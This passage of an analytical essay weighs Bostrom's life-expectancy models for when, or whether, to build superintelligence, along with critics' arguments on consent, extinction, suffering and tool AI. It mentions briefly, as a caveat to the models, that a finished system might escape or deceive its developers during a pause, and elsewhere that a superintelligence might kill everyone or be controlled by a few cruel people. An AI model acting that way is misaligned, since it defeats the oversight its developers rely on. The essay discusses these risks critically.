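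(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or when x is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60 more instead of 40, the break-even risk would be 33%.

This is the longtermist's break-even formula again, with a life under the ban worth 40/1,400, or about 3%, of a life after success.

The general version also allows for better lives. Let m<sub>0</sub> be the yearly death rate without superintelligence and m<sub>1</sub> the rate after a successful launch, with q<sub>0</sub> and q<sub>1</sub> for the quality of life before and after. Launching now is better than never launching when

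x < 1 − (q<sub>0</sub> × m<sub>1</sub>) / (q<sub>1</sub> × m<sub>0</sub>).

| Remaining years after success | Life as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (no extra years) | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| 60 | 33% | 67% | 93% |
| 1,400 | **97%** | 99% | 99.7% |

The top row follows from the formula, though Bostrom does not discuss that case. It shows that the argument can work without longer lives if superintelligence would make ordinary lives much better. A person who expects neither benefit has no reason to take any risk.

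Throughout, x is the chance of human extinction. This may be lower than the chance that developers lose control because, as Bostrom points out, a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone. Given that possibility and his other assumptions, even a 100% chance of misalignment could plausibly be tolerable.

### How long the living should wait

In the next model, the risk falls with time, so the question becomes when to launch. Similarly, a patient might reasonably postpone an operation if surgeons are getting better.

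Let p<sub>0</sub> be the risk of catastrophe if the launch is today, and suppose safety research reduces it by a fraction g each year. It is convenient to write r = −ln(1 − g), so that the risk after t years is p<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−rt</sup>. Everyone faces the death rate m<sub>0</sub> until the launch, so a share e<sup>−m<sub>0</sub>t</sup> of the people alive today live to see it. Expected remaining years are

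E(t) = (1 − e<sup>−m<sub>0</sub>t</sup>) / m<sub>0</sub> + e<sup>−m<sub>0</sub>t</sup> × (1 − p<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−rt</sup>) / m<sub>1</sub>.

The first term is the years people live while they wait. The second is the chance of living until the launch, times the chance that the launch goes well, times the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best time to launch:

t* = (1/r) × ln[ p<sub>0</sub>(m<sub>0</sub> + r) / (m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>) ].

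If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time is now.

Suppose the initial risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year. Then m<sub>0</sub> = 1/40 = 0.025, m<sub>1</sub> = 1/1,400 ≈ 0.0007 and r ≈ 0.105, so the expression in brackets is about 2.68 and t* is about 9.4 years. By then the risk has fallen to about 19%, and about 21% of the people alive today have died. Each person's chance of living to the launch and surviving it is 0.79 × 0.81, or 64%, compared with 50% for a launch today. Expected remaining life is about 910 years, compared with 700 for launching now and 40 for never launching.

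The wait ends there because each year of research reduces the risk by less than the year before. In the first year, the risk falls from 50% to 45%, so the chance of a successful launch rises by a tenth, from 50% to 55%. Only 2.5% of people die in that time, so it is worth waiting. By the tenth year, another year of research raises the chance of success from about 81% to 83%, a relative gain of about 2.5%, which no longer makes up for the deaths.

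The best wait changes with the initial risk and the pace of safety research as follows.

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | now | now | now | now | now |
| 1% | now | now | now | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | now | 8 months | **9.4 years** | 14 years | 15 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

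Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and falls at a moderate pace. If it falls very quickly, a short wait is enough, and if it hardly falls at all, people die waiting for little gain in safety. This is why launching at once is best in the top row, even with a 95% risk. Nobody knows which row describes the real world. Bostrom chose the rates to cover a wide range of possibilities, some deliberately extreme.

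Reducing the risk by one percentage point justifies a much shorter delay for people alive today than for a longtermist. If the risk is 20%, people alive today should accept a delay of about six months to lower it to 19%, whereas the shortest delay in the longtermist's table was 100 years.

### What permanence adds

In this model, a permanent ban is the best choice only if the risk is above 97% and will never fall below that level. Otherwise, some launch date, even a distant one, would give people alive today more than the 40 years they would have under the ban. But this advantage shrinks quickly as the launch is delayed. To isolate the effect of waiting, we can assume that a halt of any length removes all the risk from AI.

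| Length of halt | Share of today's people alive at the end | Expected remaining years | Risk today above which the halt beats building now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 78% | 1,099 | 21% |
| 50 years | 29% | 430 | 69% |
| 100 years | 8% | 152 | 89% |
| Permanent ban | none | 40 | 97% |

On these figures, if today's risk were 60%, a 50-year pause would be too long even if it made superintelligence perfectly safe. A permanent ban would reduce the life expectancy of each person alive today by 390 years more than the 50-year pause would, and by 112 years more than the 100-year pause would.

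The last of those numbers is too high. In the model, everyone has the same 2.5% chance of dying each year at any age, so 8% of today's population is still alive in a century. Real death rates climb steeply in old age, and anyone alive today who outlived a 100-year pause would be over 100. If one person in 1,000 outlived it, the pause would be worth about 41 years per person alive today, practically the same as the 40 for the permanent ban.

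In the early years the model errs in the other direction, because its death rate is too high. A rate of 2.5% among eight billion people means 200 million deaths a year, but about 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.8%. Most people alive are young or middle-aged and will die decades from now. If 8% of them died during a ten-year pause, instead of the model's 22%, a pause that removed all risk would be worth about 1,300 years instead of 1,099. The best wait in the worked example would also be longer. It would be about 19 years if the death rate stayed at 0.8%, but the rate rises as people age, so the best wait is between 9 and 19 years. The best pause for people alive today is therefore somewhat longer than the one Bostrom's formula gives.

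With realistic death rates, people alive today lose fairly little from a pause of a few years, a great deal from one of 50, and almost everything from one of 100. A permanent halt would be hardly any worse for them than a 100-year pause. For a longtermist, what matters is whether the halt is permanent, so she can regard the conditional treaties, which would keep superintelligence away for several decades, as a brief delay. A 60-year-old has reason to treat them as a permanent ban.

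Bostrom also worries that a moratorium meant to be brief might become a "de facto permaban", or that governments might keep extending it without ever declaring it permanent. In the worked example, waiting 9.4 years is worth 910 years and launching now is worth 700. If there is a chance c that the launch never comes, waiting is worth 910(1 − c) + 40c, which is more than 700 if c is below about 24%. A presentist who thinks that politicians would turn one pause in three into a ban should therefore prefer to launch now, even at a 50% risk.

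### Discounting later years

In the 97% figure, a year of life in the thirtieth century counts as much as next year. Many people care less about the distant future, including their own. With a discount rate of 3%, a year of life ten years from now counts for about 74% of a year today, and one a century from now for about 5%. Bostrom discounts only for this pure preference for earlier benefits, because the death rates already include the chance of dying before the later years arrive.

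In this model, the discounted value of a life is 1 divided by the sum of the discount rate and the death rate. At a 3% discount rate, the 1,400 years shrink to 1 ÷ 0.0307, or about 33, while the 40 years shrink only to 1 ÷ 0.055, or about 18. The break-even risk when the choice is to build now or never is therefore 1 − 18/33, which is 44% with unrounded numbers. At a 7% discount rate, it is 26%.

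| Discount rate | Break-even risk, life as good as now | Break-even risk, life twice as good | Best wait, life as good as now | Best wait, life twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | 99% | 9.4 years | 9.2 years |
| 1.5% | 61% | 80% | 10.4 years | 7.7 years |
| 3% | **44%** | 72% | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 5% | 32% | 66% | 12.5 years | 5.7 years |
| 7% | **26%** | 63% | 13.4 years | 4.9 years |

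The waits are for the same example as before, in which a 50% risk falls by 10% a year. Impatient people want to wait longer when superintelligence only makes life longer, because most of what they could gain is far away while the danger of the launch is immediate. They want to wait less when it also makes life twice as good, because they want the better life to start sooner.

A presentist can most easily justify a permanent ban by discounting the future. At a 3% discount rate, with no improvement in the quality of life, someone who puts the risk at 50% and expects it never to fall should support a ban. If research reduced the risk by only 0.1% a year, the best launch date in Bostrom's model would be 142 years away. Everyone now alive would be dead by then, so for them the delay would also amount to a permanent ban.

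A presentist who discounts the future can still oppose a ban if she expects superintelligence to make life much better soon. At a 3% discount rate, and with life ten times as good, the break-even risk rises back to 94%. The benefits of superintelligence in its first few decades therefore matter more to her than the chance of living to 1,000.

### A short pause at the last moment

Safety research probably does not progress at a constant rate. Until developers have a system capable of becoming superintelligent, researchers have to work on weaker ones and guess which results will carry over. Once they have it, they can test it directly, look for ways it fails, and use it to speed up their own work. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" at this point, followed by slower progress once the easier problems are solved.

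In one of his eight scenarios, the system is ready today. Research then reduces the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the next five years, and 2% a year after that. A risk that starts at 20% falls to 14% after 3.6 months, to about 10% a year later, and to only 8% after another five years.

With a 3% discount rate and some aversion to risk, the best pause is 3.6 months if the initial risk is 5%, 1.3 years if it is 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it is 80% or more. These exact lengths are artifacts of the scenario, which assumes that research slows down at those three points. More generally, it is best to pause while research is moving quickly and launch soon after it slows.

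Bostrom also considers whether someone who could speed up the work before the pause should do so, and sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In a scenario where the system would normally be five years away and today's risk is 20% or 50%, the best plan is to build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, which means launching it 3.7 years before it would otherwise have existed. If today's risk is 80%, it is better not to hurry, and to wait another 2.2 years once the system is ready.

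In practice nobody would know the initial risk, so another model adds safety tests. The decision-maker starts by treating seven possible risk levels between 1% and 99% as equally likely. A system with a 20% risk fails a given test one time in five, and one with a 95% risk nearly always fails. The decision-maker launches early if the system keeps passing and holds back if it keeps failing, rather than choosing a launch date in advance. In the scenario where the system is ready today, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to about 5 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%.

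This late pause is very different from the treaties now being proposed. A cap on computing power is meant to stop developers long before they have a system of this kind, so safety researchers would spend the whole halt at the stage where, if Bostrom is right, a year of their work achieves least. He is most attracted to a pause in which the leading developer uses up its own lead on extra precautions. Such a pause ends when a competitor catches up, so it is unlikely to become permanent. It may also be very short, because he estimates the current lead at only a few months.

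His advice depends heavily on the model's assumption that a catastrophe can happen only at launch, so a finished system is harmless while its developers study it in the laboratory. If the system could escape or deceive them during the pause, rushing to build it would be much less attractive. The model also assumes that hurrying makes the system more dangerous only by leaving less time for research beforehand. But developers who are racing to finish might well be less careful.

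### The old, the sick and the poor

The average person in the model has 40 years left to live, but the same formulas lead to quite different recommendations for people with fewer or more years left. The last column again uses a risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year.

| Years left without superintelligence | Break-even risk, no discounting | Break-even risk, 3% discount rate | Best wait, no discounting |
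|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 76% | 4 months |
| 40 | 97% | 44% | 9.4 years |
| 60 | 96% | 34% | 12.7 years |

Without discounting, all three should reject a permanent ban at nearly any level of risk, and they disagree only about how long to wait. With a 3% discount rate and a 50% risk that will not fall, the person with ten years left should want superintelligence built, while the other two should want it banned. A real 20-year-old should be willing to wait even longer than the bottom row suggests, because she is very unlikely to die in the next two decades.

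Poor people are in a similar position to the old, with less to lose if the launch goes badly and more to gain from the abundance that may follow if it goes well. People in poor countries also have less time to wait, on average. Their life expectancy at birth can be over 25 years lower than in the richest countries, and Bostrom notes that their younger populations narrow the gap in average remaining years but don't close it.

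Many philosophers accept prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch. In a world of two people who both discount at 3%, one with ten years left to live and the other with 60, the break-even risk is 55% if they count equally. It rises to 66% if the person with ten years left counts three times as much.

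That assumes the person with ten years left is worse off, which can be disputed if she has already lived 80 years. Bostrom doubts that years already lived should reduce anyone's claim. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with the same genetic disease, which will kill each at 30. There is only one dose of a drug that would let either live to 50. The 10-year-old does not seem to have a stronger claim merely because he has lived less.

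The idea that a life can be complete is a bigger threat to his argument. On what he calls the "full cup" view, dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living far beyond 70 adds little. The old then have little at stake either way, while an early launch could kill the young before they reach 70. Most of the 1,400 years lose their value, and the case for superintelligence has to rest on how much it would improve life. He accepts that the best launch date would then be significantly later.

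He rejects the view because he suspects that people hold it only because old age now brings illness, loneliness and the loss of friends. A 70-year-old restored to full health, with friends who also expected to live on, would have as much reason as anyone to want more life. He also cites a 1998 study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that very old people value the next year of life, even in hospital, but little evidence about whether they would value the next thousand.

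Prioritarians can also object that he measures who is worse off by how people fare without superintelligence. If superintelligence kills everyone, the worst-off people are the children who die at five or ten. Giving extra weight to those who end up with the least therefore pushes towards caution. Priority to the worse off favours an early launch only if we apply it to people's prospects beforehand, rather than to how their lives turn out.

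### What the result rests on

In the model, every survivor of a successful launch gets the full 1,400 years. But an aligned superintelligence might fail to stop ageing or take too long to do it, or its owners might share the treatment with only a few people. Each of these possibilities lowers the chance that a given person alive today benefits. In the next table, people who do not benefit live out their normal remaining 40 years.

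| Chance of the long life after a successful launch | Break-even risk, no discounting | Break-even risk, 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97% | 44% |
| 50% | 94% | 28% |
| 10% | 77% | **7%** |
| 1% | 25% | 0.8% |

The argument is hard to dismiss partly because doubts about the medicine do little to weaken it by themselves. In the middle column, someone who thinks superintelligence has only a one in ten chance of extending her life should still accept a 77% risk of death if she wants to maximize her life expectancy. In the right-hand column, combining the same doubts with an ordinary discount rate reduces the acceptable risk to 7%. Many people who work on AI think the danger is greater than that, and on those assumptions they could support a permanent ban solely out of concern for people alive today. A large, early improvement in quality of life would raise the acceptable risk again.

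The assumption that most needs defending is therefore that people should value very distant years of their own lives almost as much as the next few. One could reject it by discounting later years, or by holding that each extra century adds less value than the one before. Most of us seem to believe the latter, since we would refuse a coin toss that would either double our remaining years or kill us.

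The model also assumes an AI catastrophe would kill everyone quickly. A superintelligence that served a few cruel people, or kept humans alive in misery, would be worse. If the catastrophe were just bad enough to cancel out 1,400 good years of life, the break-even risk without discounting would fall from 97% to about 49%.

Finally, the model assumes that only superintelligence will greatly extend life. Better medicine from any other source would give people more time to wait, and Bostrom agrees that it could make the best launch date considerably later.

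Bostrom wrote that, all things considered, he would not endorse the person-affecting view used in his paper, but that it might be one part of a more plausible view. He was replying to critics on the forum LessWrong, some of whom thought it monstrous to leave future generations out. The paper recommends no particular policy.

A commenter on Bostrom's post calculated how long people alive today could delay launch if they cared even slightly about future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best launch date for people alive today is eight months away, and they can expect another 1,120 years of life. If they gave up a tenth of those years for future generations, they could wait 11 years. The risk at launch would then be about 6% instead of 19%, and they could still expect more than 1,000 years of life.

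## The case for never building it

Many opponents of superintelligence could accept Bostrom's life expectancy calculations and still want a ban. Some object to companies taking the risk on everyone's behalf, and others object to the world superintelligence would create even if it worked.

### Risk without consent

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) compares the head of an AI company to a taxi driver approaching a canal bridge that has begun to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carries a 1% risk of killing all four people in the car. Häggström grants that a new AI could do far more good than a slightly faster taxi ride. But it could also kill eight billion people, and the head of the AI company doesn't ask them first, as the driver asks his passengers.

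The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest chance of extinction a person would accept their "Faust parameter". He puts his own at 2%, because he hopes AI would save us from other dangers. Häggström doesn't name a figure, but his is far below the present risk, which he puts well into double digits. He also warns against applying such a limit to each new AI model separately, because at 2% per release, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

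Doctors need each patient's informed consent. In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom's 2026 paper, Häggström says this rule fits badly when a project affects everybody. If one person in a billion refused, eight people could stop superintelligence, and a similar rule in the past would have stopped most of the technology that made the world rich. Requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a blanket prohibition, which even Häggström might call "a bit much". He therefore asks for collective consent from at least "a solid majority of the world's population", through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it.

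Häggström complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, and finds the omission shockingly elitist. He expects that most ordinary people would think you were on drugs if you asked what risk of dying in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000. Bostrom's paper does contain a partial answer, which is that people's stated preferences may not match their interests, because they may misjudge how risky AI is or how good life would be afterwards. Häggström calls this reasoning paternalism. He doesn't oppose all paternalism, but he opposes a version that offers people very long lives at a 95% risk of killing them.

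A better reply is that a ban needs consent too. If 60% of the world voted for one, the other 40% would lose their chance of a cure without having agreed to it, and many of them might be old or ill. The patient in Bostrom's comparison with surgery can decide for himself, but eight billion people would have to share one decision about superintelligence. Häggström could answer that people need permission to endanger others but not to leave them as they are.

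The need for consent supports a ban that lasts until a majority agrees to lift it. That majority could vote to go ahead at a 20% risk, so the ban might end before superintelligence was safe. Only giving each individual a veto would make the ban permanent in practice. A majority might never agree to lift it, but then the ban would last because people kept choosing it.

### What people want besides longer lives

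Several of Bostrom's critics on LessWrong objected that a count of life-years leaves out most of what people care about, such as their children's happiness, the world's survival and, for many, living in a world they understand. One critic added that in Bostrom's surgery comparison, a planner who adds up years of healthy life decides when to operate, and the patient's own wishes play no part.

Bostrom replied that he had discussed concern for relatives, and that much of it cancels out. A grandmother may want to delay superintelligence for the sake of her grandchildren, who have time to wait, while they may want to hurry it for her sake. This is plausible when the choice is about timing. But if the choice is between building superintelligence now and banning it permanently, concern for a child's lifespan makes little difference in his model, because the child would also lose the long life under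 a ban. For a child with 75 years left, the break-even risk is about 95% instead of 97%.

Concern for humanity's survival makes a much bigger difference. Bostrom said that it needs a separate analysis, but a small change to his model shows roughly what it does. Let V be the number of years of her own life that a person considers equal in value to humanity surviving after her. Assume for now that humanity is certain to survive under a ban. If x is the risk that superintelligence kills everyone, she should want someone to build it when

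(1 − x) × (1,400 + V) > 40 + V,

or when x is below 1,360 / (1,400 + V).

| Value of humanity's survival, in years of her own life | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97% |
| 40 | 94% |
| 400 | 76% |
| 1,400 | **49%** |
| 14,000 | **9%** |

If humanity had only a 50% chance of surviving under the ban, and a successful superintelligence removed all other dangers, the figure in the last row would rise to 54%. So even someone who cares far more about humanity than about herself has to consider how safe the world would be without superintelligence.

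Nobody knows what V is for a typical person. One of Bostrom's critics pointed out that governments plan climate policy decades ahead and try to contain nuclear waste for centuries. He also thought nearly any politician would be horrified by a world in which everyone became infertile but lived happily until death, though this would be no loss in Bostrom's model. Bostrom answered that governments spend much more on people alive now than on future generations, whom they may even harm on balance by leaving large debts.

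Private savings are poor evidence of how much people care about distant generations. Others have argued, along similar lines, that people who cared greatly would save far more of their income for them, but nobody expects a bigger bank balance to save humanity from extinction. A vote on whether to accept a large extinction risk for the sake of longer lives would be better evidence. Häggström would presumably expect voters to refuse, and he is probably right if the risk is anywhere near the levels in Bostrom's tables.

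A person who wants humanity to survive has no reason to keep the ban once superintelligence is safe. But safety isn't enough for people who want the world to stay recognisable. Many religious and conservative people see the pursuit of immortality as hubris, and cite the stories of Babel, Prometheus and Frankenstein. They might dislike a successful superintelligence almost as much as a failed one, which is a reason for a permanent ban.

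One reply is that people who don't want to live for 1,000 years could refuse the treatment, whereas a ban would deny it to everyone. This answers only part of the objection, since nobody could refuse to live in the changed world. But a ban wouldn't keep the world familiar either. Even without superintelligence, the world changed so much that someone born in 1850 would have understood little of it in 1950. Later generations also may not share our idea of what is familiar.

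### Killing 97% of people to give 3% very long lives

In footnote 21, Bostrom notes that x in his simplest model could also stand for the expected fraction of the population that dies. A critic took this literally and proposed a deal in which somebody kills 97% of people today so that the other 3% can live another 1,400 years. Out of eight billion people, the 240 million survivors would have 336 billion years between them, compared with 320 billion if everyone lived out their remaining 40 years. The deal therefore comes out ahead in the model, but nearly everyone would find it monstrous.

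The critic argued that Bostrom's gamble is even worse than the deal. After the deal, the survivors could have children and rebuild, whereas a gamble with a 97% risk will probably leave nobody alive. So anyone who cares at all about future generations should prefer the deal to the gamble, and should reject the gamble if the deal is intolerable. Choosing the survivors by lottery, or keeping families and friends together, would hardly help.

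Bostrom replied that his model shows only that life expectancy rises at any risk below 97%, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. His later models account for other factors, such as each extra year being worth less than the one before. He also thought that killing a random part of the population might differ morally from letting technology advance, even if both had the same consequences by some measure. A lottery gives everyone the same chance but leaves them with extremely unequal lives, which many egalitarians consider bad in itself.

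One can therefore accept the gamble and reject the deal without contradiction, because the deal's survivors owe their long lives to the killing of everyone else, whereas nobody in the gamble gains from anyone's death. The comparison still shows how large the risks in these models are. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch in the model without discounting is after about nine years, when the risk is still 32%. The equivalent deal would kill about 2.5 billion people.

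On this argument, how long the ban should last depends on how many deaths one would accept. At a risk of 1%, the equivalent deal kills 80 million people, and many of us would still refuse. At one in a billion, it kills eight, fewer than die on the world's roads in five minutes. Someone who refused even then would have a reason for a permanent ban, but the same standard would also have ruled out building roads.

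### Does a ban kill people or fail to save them?

Most people think killing someone is worse than letting someone die. If superintelligence kills everyone, its developers will have killed them. If governments ban it and people go on dying of old age, arguably ageing killed those people and the governments only failed to save them. On this view, deaths caused by superintelligence should count for more than deaths from ageing under a ban, whereas Bostrom's model counts them equally.

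Supporters of faster AI development reject this description of a ban. They say that a government that forcibly stops companies from finding a cure for cancer harms the patients who then die, just as a gunman who stops a surgeon from operating harms the patient. Their opponents reply that nobody has a right to the results of research that has not happened yet. A patient can sue a factory whose pollution gave her cancer, but she cannot sue a scientist who retired a year before he would have discovered the cure, or an agency that turned down his grant.

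The comparison with the retired scientist is weak, because he only stops helping, whereas a ban prevents other people from helping. Whether that is seriously wrong depends on what the helpers are doing. A man who blocks an ambulance out of spite is to blame if the patient inside dies. A police officer who blocks it because it is about to drive through a crowd has a good defence, even if the patient dies. Banning a dangerous superintelligence is like what the officer does, though banning one that engineers had made safe would be more like what the spiteful man does.

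The distinction between killing and failing to save therefore supports a ban only while superintelligence is dangerous. Its effect on the break-even risk depends on how much worse killing is. Suppose that each year of life an AI catastrophe takes away counts k times as much as a year people lose because of the ban. Each person stands to lose 40 years from a catastrophe and to gain 1,360 from a success, so building is better when

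(1 − x) × 1,360 > k × 40 × x.

If k is 10, the break-even risk falls from 97% to 77%. If k is 100, it is 25%, and if k is 1,000, it is about 3%. Someone who thinks killing is 100 times as bad as failing to save should still accept a risk of up to 25%, provided she believes the 1,400-year figure.

Many people would refuse to do this calculation because they treat the wrongness of killing as a rule, not a number. But an absolute rule against actions that might kill someone would forbid driving and most of medicine. They need to say how much risk the rule permits, and the ban should end once the risk from superintelligence falls below that level.

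### How bad would extinction be?

Someone who gives no weight to people who will never exist may still have strong reasons to prevent extinction. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. On an "equivalence view", extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths involved in going extinct. On a "further-loss view", being extinct is bad as well. Parfit held such a view, and thought the difference between 99% and 100% of people dying was far greater than the difference between 99% and none. Pro-extinctionists think being extinct would be better than carrying on, although nearly all oppose killing anyone to bring it about.

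Torres holds an equivalence view "with some qualifications", is not a pro-extinctionist, and is sceptical that superintelligence will probably kill us. The paper doesn't call for a ban, but Torres thinks a violent extinction would be so horrendous that we have very strong reasons to prevent it. We find it hard to appreciate how horrendous, because our sympathy does not grow with the number of victims. The process might also cause a kind of suffering that other disasters don't. People in trouble often comfort each other by saying that it isn't the end of the world, but during an extinction that would no longer be true. Bostrom's models leave out such suffering because they count only the years that people lose.

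An equivalence theorist has much less reason to want a permanent ban. She could object to a superintelligence that killed people, but presumably not to one that honestly persuaded everyone to stop having children, even if humanity then died out over 120 years. She also has to count the deaths a ban would fail to prevent. About 62 million people die each year, and at that rate as many people will die in the next 130 years as are alive today. Torres counts involuntary premature deaths as bad, and whether a death at 85 is premature may depend on whether medicine could have prevented it.

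A further-loss view can give stronger support to a permanent ban, and it need not involve adding up happy lives. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler, whom Torres quotes, sees a close connection between valuing something and wanting it to last. Friendship, singing and family celebrations would end if humanity did. Someone who values them in this way might not care whether trillions of strangers live around other stars, but would very much want human life to continue.

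Such a person may also care which species carries it on. Torres points out that Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". By that definition, humanity would survive even if a superintelligence killed every *Homo sapiens* and lived on in our place. So two people who want to prevent human extinction can disagree about whether our species should survive. Anyone who wants *Homo sapiens* to survive might reject even a peaceful, gradual replacement by artificial or enhanced descendants. If superintelligence would eventually lead to that, she has a reason to ban it permanently. But superintelligence might not lead to replacement, since people who controlled a safe one could use it to protect the species. A presentist would add that no one alive is worse off if their great-grandchildren freely choose to become something else.

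### A long future on Earth

A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum described being sceptical of technology *because* of longtermism. Most longtermists who oppose a permanent ban have space settlement in mind, but this person thought the human beings who could live on Earth would be enough. On their view, only living organisms can be people, so digital minds can't, and how well people live matters more than how many of them there are. The astronomer Carl Sagan, whom Torres cites, estimated that 500 trillion people could live over the next ten million years, assuming a steady population and lives of about a century.

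If those lives contain nearly all the value the future could have, a ban gives up little, and the verdict depends almost entirely on humanity's chance of surviving without superintelligence. If that chance is 90%, a permanent ban is better than building whenever the risk from AI is above 10%. If it is 50%, the risk has to be above 50%.

Critics of this view will say that denying a digital mind could be a person is prejudice. Even without digital minds, biological humans could live around other stars, and it is hard to see why their lives should matter less than lives on Earth. A contented longtermist also has no reason to keep the ban if superintelligence becomes safe enough to protect the Earth from other dangers. Until then she can wait a very long time, since she loses nothing when distant galaxies move out of reach. Her view therefore strongly supports a long pause, but it supports a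 permanent ban only if superintelligence will always be at least as dangerous as living without it.

### The spread of suffering

Some writers think preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness, and a few think nothing else matters. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, define a suffering risk as the possibility of severe suffering on a scale that vastly exceeds all the suffering on Earth so far. They use Bostrom's estimate of 10<sup>25</sup> minds per star. If only one in a trillion of those minds lived in agony, there would be 10<sup>13</sup> victims around a single star.

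On the total view, enough happiness elsewhere could make up for this. Sotala and Gloor describe several beliefs that lead people to disagree. One is that no amount of happiness can make up for torture. Another, which they find in Epicurean and Buddhist thought, is that happiness is just the absence of suffering, so nothing is lost if happy people never exist. Someone with either belief might want a permanent ban even if engineers could make superintelligence perfectly obedient, because people could still use it to fill the galaxy with minds, some of which would suffer terribly.

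Some of Bostrom's critics on LessWrong worry about an obedient superintelligence, because if a few people controlled it, everyone else might live in permanent servitude with no means of resisting. Others replied that masters would have no economic use for servants once machines did all the work better. That is true, but people have never been cruel or sought to dominate others for economic reasons alone. This fear justifies a ban until no small group can take control of superintelligence, a condition that may be harder to meet than technical safety.

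Sotala and Gloor think superintelligence could prevent suffering on this scale as well as cause it, so they do not conclude that humanity should give it up. People might settle space without superintelligence and take slavery or factory farming with them, and a superintelligence with the right goals might stop these practices. A ban would also leave today's suffering in place, including a great deal that better medicine could relieve.

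Suffering-focused views can also support much more than a ban. In an exchange with another user, the contributor who was content with life on Earth had to choose between an empty universe and a utopia that was perfect except for one second of mild headache. The contributor hesitantly said that the empty universe seemed the more rational choice. Anyone who believes that has little reason to want humanity to survive, with or without superintelligence.

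For someone with a less extreme view, the decision depends on whether vast suffering is more likely with superintelligence or under a permanent ban. If the chance were 1% under the ban and 2% with superintelligence, she should prefer the ban, however wonderful the other 98% of outcomes might be. If better safeguards later cut the 2% to 0.5%, she should want the ban lifted.

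## Could tool AI greatly extend the lives of people alive today?

A presentist who rejects a permanent ban usually compares a life expectancy of 1,400 years with superintelligence to one of 40 years without it. The 40-year figure assumes that medicine will never extend lives much under a ban. If medicine could extend them greatly, people alive today would have far less reason to accept a risk of extinction, because the break-even risk is 1 minus the ratio of life expectancy without superintelligence to life expectancy with it.

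Suppose people living under a ban have a chance q of getting the 1,400-year life anyway, through tool AI or ordinary medical research. Their life expectancy is then 40 + 1,360q, and the break-even risk is

1 − (40 + 1,360q) / 1,400 ≈ 0.97 × (1 − q).

Each percentage point of q therefore lowers the break-even risk by about one percentage point. If q is 20%, people can expect 312 years under the ban, and the break-even risk falls from 97% to about 78%.

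| Chance of the long life under a ban | Break-even risk, no discounting | Break-even risk, 3% discount rate | No discounting, if superintelligence has only a 50% chance of defeating ageing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | 44% | 94% |
| 10% | 87% | 40% | 76% |
| 20% | **78%** | 35% | 57% |
| 50% | **49%** | 22% | 0% |

The last column matters because many doubts about tool AI are doubts about biology. Someone who suspects that ageing is too complicated to reverse should expect less from superintelligence too. If she thinks each has an even chance of reversing it, the prospect of a longer life gives her no reason to accept any risk from building superintelligence.

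The table also assumes that the treatment would arrive immediately. In Bostrom's basic model, only 47% of people alive today would live another 30 years. If tool AI had a 20% chance of producing the treatment in 30 years, the average person alive today would have about a 9% chance of receiving it, and the break-even risk would be 88%.

### Bostrom's runs with falling death rates

Bostrom expects that if death rates change sharply just before superintelligence arrives, they are more likely to rise than fall. New treatments have to pass long clinical trials and then reach billions of people, while advanced AI could quickly help someone make a biological weapon or fly a swarm of armed drones. But he also modeled a hopeful case in which everyone's yearly risk of death drops to 0.07% as soon as a system capable of becoming superintelligent exists. The next table shows the best pause length in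 his scenario where that system is ready today and safety research moves fast at first, then slows.

| Risk when the system is ready | Ordinary death rates, 3% discount rate | Ageing cured, 3% discount rate | Ageing cured, 1.5% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 months | 4.9 months | 1.3 years |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 5.1 years |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 14.9 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 18 years | 33.8 years |
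| 95% | 6.3 years | 24.7 years | 41.2 years |

A cure for ageing makes less difference than one might expect at the higher discount rate of 3%. Bostrom explains that most of the gains in safety come early, and that the discount rate matters far more than a 0.07% death rate. The cure makes still less difference if the system is 20 years away and research lowers the risk by 10% a year until then. In that case, even if the risk is 80% today, the cure lengthens the best pause only from 3.6 months to 1.3 years.

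Every one of these runs ends in a launch, even when the risk starts at 99%. People who already live 1,400 years would gain no extra years from superintelligence, but they still launch because the runs assume that it would make life twice as good. If it made life neither longer nor better, people alive today would lose nothing from a permanent ban. If it made life twice as good, the break-even risk for building now or never would be 50%, ignoring risk aversion. Even with a complete cure for ageing, a presentist would therefore not support a ban unless she thought that superintelligence would improve her life only modestly, or that the risk would stay high.

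Even partial progress against ageing would lengthen the best wait. In Bostrom's simplest timing model, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years. If better medicine halved the death rate, his formula would give about 15 years. If it cut the death rate by 90%, the best wait would be 32 years, by which time the risk would be below 2%.

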